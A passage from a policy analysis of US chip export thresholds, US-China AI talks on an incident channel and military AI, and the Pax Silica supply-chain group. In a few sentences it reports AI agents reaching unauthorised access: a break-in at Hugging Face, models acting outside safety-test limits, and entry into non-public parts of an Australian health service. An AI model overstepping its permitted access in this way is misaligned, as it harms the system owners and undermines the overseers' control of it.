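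Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score of 4,992 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both levels, Nvidia could sell it without a licence. The slower connections mattered mainly when developers linked many chips to train a large model.

A year later the United States replaced the connection speed criterion with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Density is the processing score divided by the chip's area. Any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800, and exporters had to give notice before selling some weaker chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have required notice.

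| American rule | Level | What falls just below it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and connections of 600 gigabytes per second | The A800, with 4,992 and 400 |
| October 2023 | Score of 4,800, with a lower tier from 2,400 | The H20, with 2,368 |
| November 2026 | Combined score of 12 million for rented chips | 700 H200 chips, with about 11.1 million |

A developer facing a capability threshold has the same incentive to stop just short of it. The EU can respond by designating a model that falls below its compute threshold. The American government did something similar in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, though it allowed sales again within months.

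The government later loosened its rules for chips above the threshold. The H200, which scores about 15,800, was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That score is more than three times the level at which officials would have refused a sale in 2022.

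#### Recruiting allies

Limits on chips would have achieved little if China could buy the machines to make its own. In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands on restricting those machines. The three governments did not publish it, and the Japanese and Dutch each issued national rules later that year. The three countries host the companies that make most of the essential equipment, so a very small group achieved high coverage. Washington also had a strong outside option, because it applies its export rules to many foreign products made with American technology. Mondaq reports that the United States in turn extended its own equipment controls in October 2023, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch ones.

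#### The rule on rented chips

All these limits applied to chips shipped to China, not to chips that Chinese companies used in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Biden administration issued worldwide chip export rules in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was among Oracle's largest cloud customers. He also said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, a lot of it for Chinese companies.

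On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to a combined processing score above 12 million. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence, and the limit applies across linked data centres that share work. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would be more useful for running models than for training a large one.

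The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit is a score of 12 million, which equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed a developer would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and more than four years to reach California's 10²⁶. The United States has therefore set a fairly low compute limit for Chinese developers that rent American chips abroad, but has no federal threshold for its own developers. The limit is meant to protect an American advantage, not to make models safer, but the same method would work for a safety threshold.

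The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. This suggests that forums can compete within a single administration.

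The limit will also become less effective if China stops needing American chips. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they built up their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI talks with China. The Biden administration held one round, in Geneva in May 2024. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again at three summits in 2026.

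The US and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in mid-May. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to an official dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the two governments described the summit as a whole quite differently, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they did not discuss chip export controls. Leaving the controls out made a quick agreement easier, but it also excluded what China probably wanted most. Linking the two issues might have won a stricter agreement, but the United States has so far not offered to relax the controls.

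Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of their meeting, Trump posted that AI was high on the agenda but that he aimed to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Hours later, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

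The summit produced the first published commitments. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), made the same two commitments but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

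Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems beyond human ability. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The difference in terms matters little for a hotline, but negotiators writing a threshold will need to agree on a definition of the systems it covers.

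Bessent set out an agenda for the November summit in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects.

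Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and that Trump proposed cooperating on super intelligence, farm products and energy. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The account does not mention the incident channel or any agreement on military AI.

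| Subject | In a published text? | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Yes, in both governments' September statements | Who takes part, and whether it can decide anything |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes, in both | Which incidents count, who staffs it, what follows an alert |
| Sharing methods of testing models | Only as an expectation in Bessent's speech | Which tests, and whether China wants this |
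| Human involvement in military decisions | No, only in Bessent's television interview | What counts as involvement, and in which decisions |
| Capability threshold | No | Everything |

#### When to send an alert

The incident channel was not working in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. The channel also needs its own threshold, since someone has to decide when an incident is serious enough to report.

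Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July would probably meet Triolo's trigger but not Chan's.

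A low trigger gives earlier warning but makes each government reveal more about its companies' failures. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. California and New York have passed laws requiring this, but Congress has not. The September announcement of the channel left unclear which incidents would justify using it, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

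Without a shared definition, an alert could make a crisis worse. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack. A channel is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China declined.

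The case for building the channel now is still reasonable. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) argues that expectations should be low, but that the two countries will need such contacts when the dangers are harder to ignore. Models from companies in both countries, including Gemini from Google and Kimi-K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, have acted outside the limits of safety tests, so each government would have something to report. Officials could begin with a narrow trigger and broaden it as they gained confidence in each other.

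The next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expects Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time in 2026. By early December, neither leader had announced a text on AI thresholds for that meeting.

#### The understanding on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

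The Straits Times quoted Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. The later version is much narrower, because a commander could order an attack and then let drones choose their own targets for a week without violating it. It is unclear from either version whether a person must approve a decision or only be able to stop it.

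The leaders were willing to put other military commitments in writing. On the day of their meeting, they and Russia published a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. The 2026 understanding seems to cover more decisions than the 2024 agreement but is easier to deny.

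An oral promise can still be useful, because officials on both sides can cite it when they argue against handing decisions to machines. At that week's Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the American delegation mentioned the leaders' discussion. But another government cannot check an oral promise, and a future president may not feel bound by it.

### Pax Silica

The United States has put more in writing with its partners than with China. Its main group for AI supply chains, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a declaration that Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed. The State Department said then that the group aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies" on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries, and was not meant to isolate anyone.

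On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, signed by the same six countries along with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised coordinated action against economic coercion and market distortion. According to VOA, they will also work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, energy supplies and networks that the industry depends on.

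The declaration is about who gets the technology, so it doesn't restrict what developers in member countries can train. But if the members agreed on a capability threshold, the group could enforce it, for example by refusing chips to developers whose models had not been tested. Access to the New York and London financial markets provided similar leverage for bank capital rules. The group would need more members to enforce a threshold well, because neither Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, nor the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines needed to produce them, signed the declaration.

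Membership has not protected countries from American rules. On the day of the announcement, BIS issued a chip rule that requires licences for shipments to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. The rule also makes it harder for Israeli chip designers to have their products made, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). All three countries had just signed the declaration. The United States may have good reasons to worry about smuggling through some of its partners, but partners that receive so little in return may be less willing to accept a burdensome threshold later.

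Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded the next day that AI should benefit all of humanity and that China opposed "exclusive groupings" and dividing countries by ideology. The complaint is fair as a description of Pax Silica, whose members chose each other, but less convincing as a general principle. China was holding its own private talks with the United States that week, and in 2025 it used its control of rare earth exports to pressure other countries, the sort of coercion Pax Silica says it wants to resist.

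### Deciding for everyone else

The talks between the United States and China have drawn a similar complaint. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, contrasts the September Call for Control with the "private room" that the two powers built for themselves a few days later. It warns that Washington and Beijing could decide what counts as an incident or a capability threshold and then present their definitions to the world as fact. Trump gave critics more reason to worry on 20 November when, according to Global Times, he portrayed the two countries as the only leading players in AI.

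Speed is the usual argument for a bilateral deal. Bessent proposed the alert system on 20 September, and the two presidents agreed to it within a week. The UN took about six months just to appoint its scientific panel after creating it. But the September agreement was quick partly because it left out everything difficult, and two months later the alert system still did not work. The American and British regulators took longer over their bank capital proposal, but they defined their terms before announcing it.

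A better argument for a bilateral deal is coverage. The two countries control most of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so a threshold they both enforced would apply to most frontier development, and no third country could block it. In the voting model, though, a bilateral deal can be only as strict as the less willing government will accept. If Trump was right that China also wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, that limit is close to zero. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted in VOA's report on the channel, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

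Basel is also an imperfect precedent for these talks. The American and British regulators wanted similar rules and could jointly threaten banks from elsewhere, whereas the United States and China are each other's main rivals and each mostly wants to restrain the other. They could still agree on a threshold, as the Americans and Soviets did with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, but they would find it harder to act together against anyone who ignored it. Pax Silica resembles the American and British partnership more closely, but its threshold would not cover China, the second-largest AI power, as long as China stays outside the group.

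The excluded countries have two grievances. The first is that they face the dangers but may not be warned. In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Even a working channel between Washington and Beijing would not have entitled Australia to an alert. The two powers could easily fix this by publishing their trigger and promising to notify any country that an incident affects.

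Their other grievance is harder to resolve, because a safety threshold might also keep them from catching up. According to Roytburg, Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council in September that governments must not use safety measures to deny others technology. If the United States and China banned training above a level that their own best models had already reached, they would keep their lead, and everyone else would have to stop at or below that level. Such a rule might make the world safer, but poorer countries would reasonably ask for access to the existing models in return.

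The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also began as a text by two powers, shows what outsiders can gain. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The drafts defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had tested a weapon before 1967, which allowed the five existing nuclear powers to keep their weapons. Other governments could not change that definition, but they won stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks before the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968. India rejected the treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

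The two powers made those concessions because the treaty depended on other countries agreeing not to build weapons. A bilateral threshold on frontier AI could take effect without anyone else's signature, so outsiders have less to bargain with. The Tribune column suggests that India use Washington and Beijing's competition for its market to influence the definitions now. The Netherlands could use its chipmaking machines in the same way, and Malaysia its data centres, but their influence would be greatest before the two powers agreed on a number.
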